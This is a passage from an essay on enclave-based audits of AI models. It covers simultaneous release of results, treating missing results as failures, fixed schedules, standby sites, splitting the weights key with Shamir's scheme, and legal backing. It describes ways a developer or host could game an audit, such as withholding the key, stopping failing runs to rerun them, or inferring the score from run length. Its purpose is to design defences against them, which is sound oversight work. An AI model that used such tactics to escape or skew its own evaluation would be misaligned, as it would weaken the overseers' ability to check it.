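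Designers have to build in a guarantee that no party receives its results before the others, because enclave protocols often omit it. For example, *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) allows a corrupted recipient to get its output before the honest recipients get theirs.

A host might also guess the score while the audit is running. A refusal is usually much shorter than a page of dangerous instructions, so the run's length or power use could be a clue. The enclave can hide some of these clues by always running for the same length of time.

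Simultaneous release does little to stop a developer that expects to fail from withholding the key. The developer doesn't need to see the official score first, because it can run similar tests on its own model beforehand. Only a rule that attaches a consequence to a missing result can address this.

### Counting a missing result as a failure

If a missing result counts as a failure, a developer gains nothing by stopping an audit it would have failed. But honest developers can then fail because of an outage. With a 3 percent outage rate, an average of 2.7 in every 100 audits would be counted as failures when the model would have passed. Allowing one rerun reduces the chance of an accidental failure to 0.03², or about 1 in 1,100.

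Reruns allow selective stopping again if the host can see the score before deciding whether to stop a run. Suppose a model near the pass mark passes only 30 percent of runs because its answers vary. A host that could stop each failing run and try again, up to three runs in all, would raise the chance of a pass to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. The parties can prevent this by hiding the score from the host, or by fixing the random choices in advance so that a rerun gives the same answers.

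Who should bear the consequence of a missing result depends on who hosts the audit. At the developer's site, counting a missing result as a failure penalizes the party that can cut the power. At the regulator's site, the same rule would let the regulator fail any model by turning off its own server. Allowing the developer to release its model if the regulator misses a deadline protects the developer, but it also lets the regulator approve a politically favored model by doing nothing. Neither rule seems safe at a site that one side controls, so I think the audit should move to another site after a second interruption, before anyone assigns a pass or a failure.

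### Fixed schedules

A schedule makes it harder for either side to time an audit to its own advantage. Without a schedule, a developer can postpone the audit until it has trained the model to pass, and an auditor can keep a disfavored company waiting. A schedule can also help show who caused a delay, if each party has its own deadline and a public log records each step.

| Deadline | Step the log should show | Who has to explain its absence |
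|---|---|---|
| A week before | The auditor deposits the encrypted tests and their hash | Auditor |
| A week before | The developer deposits the encrypted weights and their hash | Developer |
| 9:00 | The enclave publishes its attestation | Launcher and host |
| 10:00 | The developer releases the key or names a failed check | Developer |
| 18:00 | The enclave publishes the encrypted score | Host |

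The log shows which step is missing, but not always who is to blame. For example, if the host blocks the message containing the key, it looks as if the developer withheld it. The developer can protect itself by sending the message through a witness who records the time. If the power fails, inspectors in the room can report whether someone unplugged the machine or the whole street lost power.

### A second site

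If two sites fail independently, each with a 3 percent outage rate, both will be down in 0.09 percent of audits. A second site also prevents any single host from suppressing a result. But it puts the weights and tests in two enclaves, a drawback shared by Schnabl and colleagues' proposal to use chips from several makers.

Keeping the second site on standby avoids most of that risk. It stores only encrypted files, and the developer releases the key there only if the first run fails. If each site has a 1 percent chance of leaking any secrets it decrypts, running the audit at both raises the total risk to almost 2 percent, while a standby site used in 3 percent of audits raises it to about 1.03 percent. The standby site needs a different host, power supply and network, or the same person could turn off both. It should also be a site the developer would have accepted as the main one, since someone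 who wanted the audit to take place there could otherwise sabotage the first run.

### Splitting the key to the weights

A developer can withhold the key wherever the machine is hosted, but splitting the key in advance can prevent this. The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can reconstruct it, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it.

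When *k* is 2, the method uses a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The first holder gets the value at *x* = 1, which is 10. The second gets 13 and the third gets 16. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the key where *x* is 0. One holder can't find the key alone, because lines through a single point can give any key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that keeps a single point from narrowing down the possibilities.

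Any *k* of the *n* holders can release the key, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it, because fewer than *k* would then remain. The table shows the possible values of *k* for three holders, and how often accidents would prevent a release if each holder were independently unavailable 3 percent of the time.

| Shares needed | Who can release the key | Who can block it | Blocked by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
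| 1 of 3 | Any one holder | Only all three together | 0.003% |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two | 0.26% |
| 3 of 3 | Only all three together | Any one | 8.7% |

Suppose the developer, the regulator and a neutral body each hold one share of the key to the weights, and any two shares are enough to release it. The regulator can't open the weights alone, but it can do so with the neutral body, even if the developer objects. The developer would probably accept losing its veto only if it trusted the neutral body more than it trusted the regulator, or if the law required it to.

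Each holder should check the enclave's attestation and then send its share directly to the enclave. If the holders combined the shares on an ordinary computer, its owner would have the key. They also need a trial run before the audit, because a developer could deposit a damaged file or shares of the wrong key. In the trial, an enclave could combine the shares, decrypt the file and confirm its hash without running the model.

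Related systems can identify a participant who disrupts the process. *LaTSEC* (2026) describes a joint signing scheme in which a signer who deviates from the procedure stops the session, and the others learn who it was. In tests with altered messages, the scheme identified only the deviating signers. But everyone in the chosen group had to stay online for all three rounds. In groups of 26, only about 10 signers on average contributed to the final signature, yet any of the others could have ended the session. Key holders therefore need a way to retry with a different group. Silence is also harder to judge than a false message, because the network may be at fault.

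Splitting the key among several holders controls who can start an audit but doesn't protect the weights while the audit is running. After the enclave receives the key, it keeps the decrypted weights in its memory, as Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes for a similar system. A hostile host that can attack that memory may copy the weights no matter how many people had to approve the key's release, and the holders can't undo this by refusing later requests.

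### What a contract can do and what needs a law

The parties can set up most of these remedies by contract if they all want an audit. The law matters when one party doesn't want an audit, or when the penalty has to bind people who didn't sign the contract.

| Remedy | What a contract can supply | What needs a law |
|---|---|---|
| Missing result counts as a failure | The auditor withholds its certificate, and customers can refuse an uncertified model | Blocking the model's release to the public |
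| Release to everyone at once | The parties name the recipients and write them into the enclave's program | A public right to the result when the parties want it kept secret |
| Fixed schedule | Deadlines, and payments for missing them | Making an unwilling developer take part |
| Second site | A standby host and a way to pay for it | Making a developer send its weights there |
| Split key | Named holders and conditions for releasing their shares | Making a developer give up its veto |

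A developer has little reason to get a certificate unless someone demands it. A bank might refuse to buy an uncertified model, and an insurer might refuse to cover one, but a developer that sells mainly to the public could ignore both. If the law required approval before release, as the proposed MONITOR Act would, a model without an audit result would stay off the market, and no separate penalty would be needed. The law would also have to set a deadline for the regulator and provide an appeal, since the regulator could otherwise block a product just by delaying.

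A contract between the developer and the auditor cannot stop a government from seizing the machine. A treaty might protect a site that belongs to an international organization, and a national law can require a court order before any seizure. Otherwise, the parties can agree in advance that a seizure counts as neither a pass nor a failure, and that the audit will move to a standby site in another country. The move only works if the encrypted weights are already at the standby site, because a government that seizes the first site may also forbid their export.
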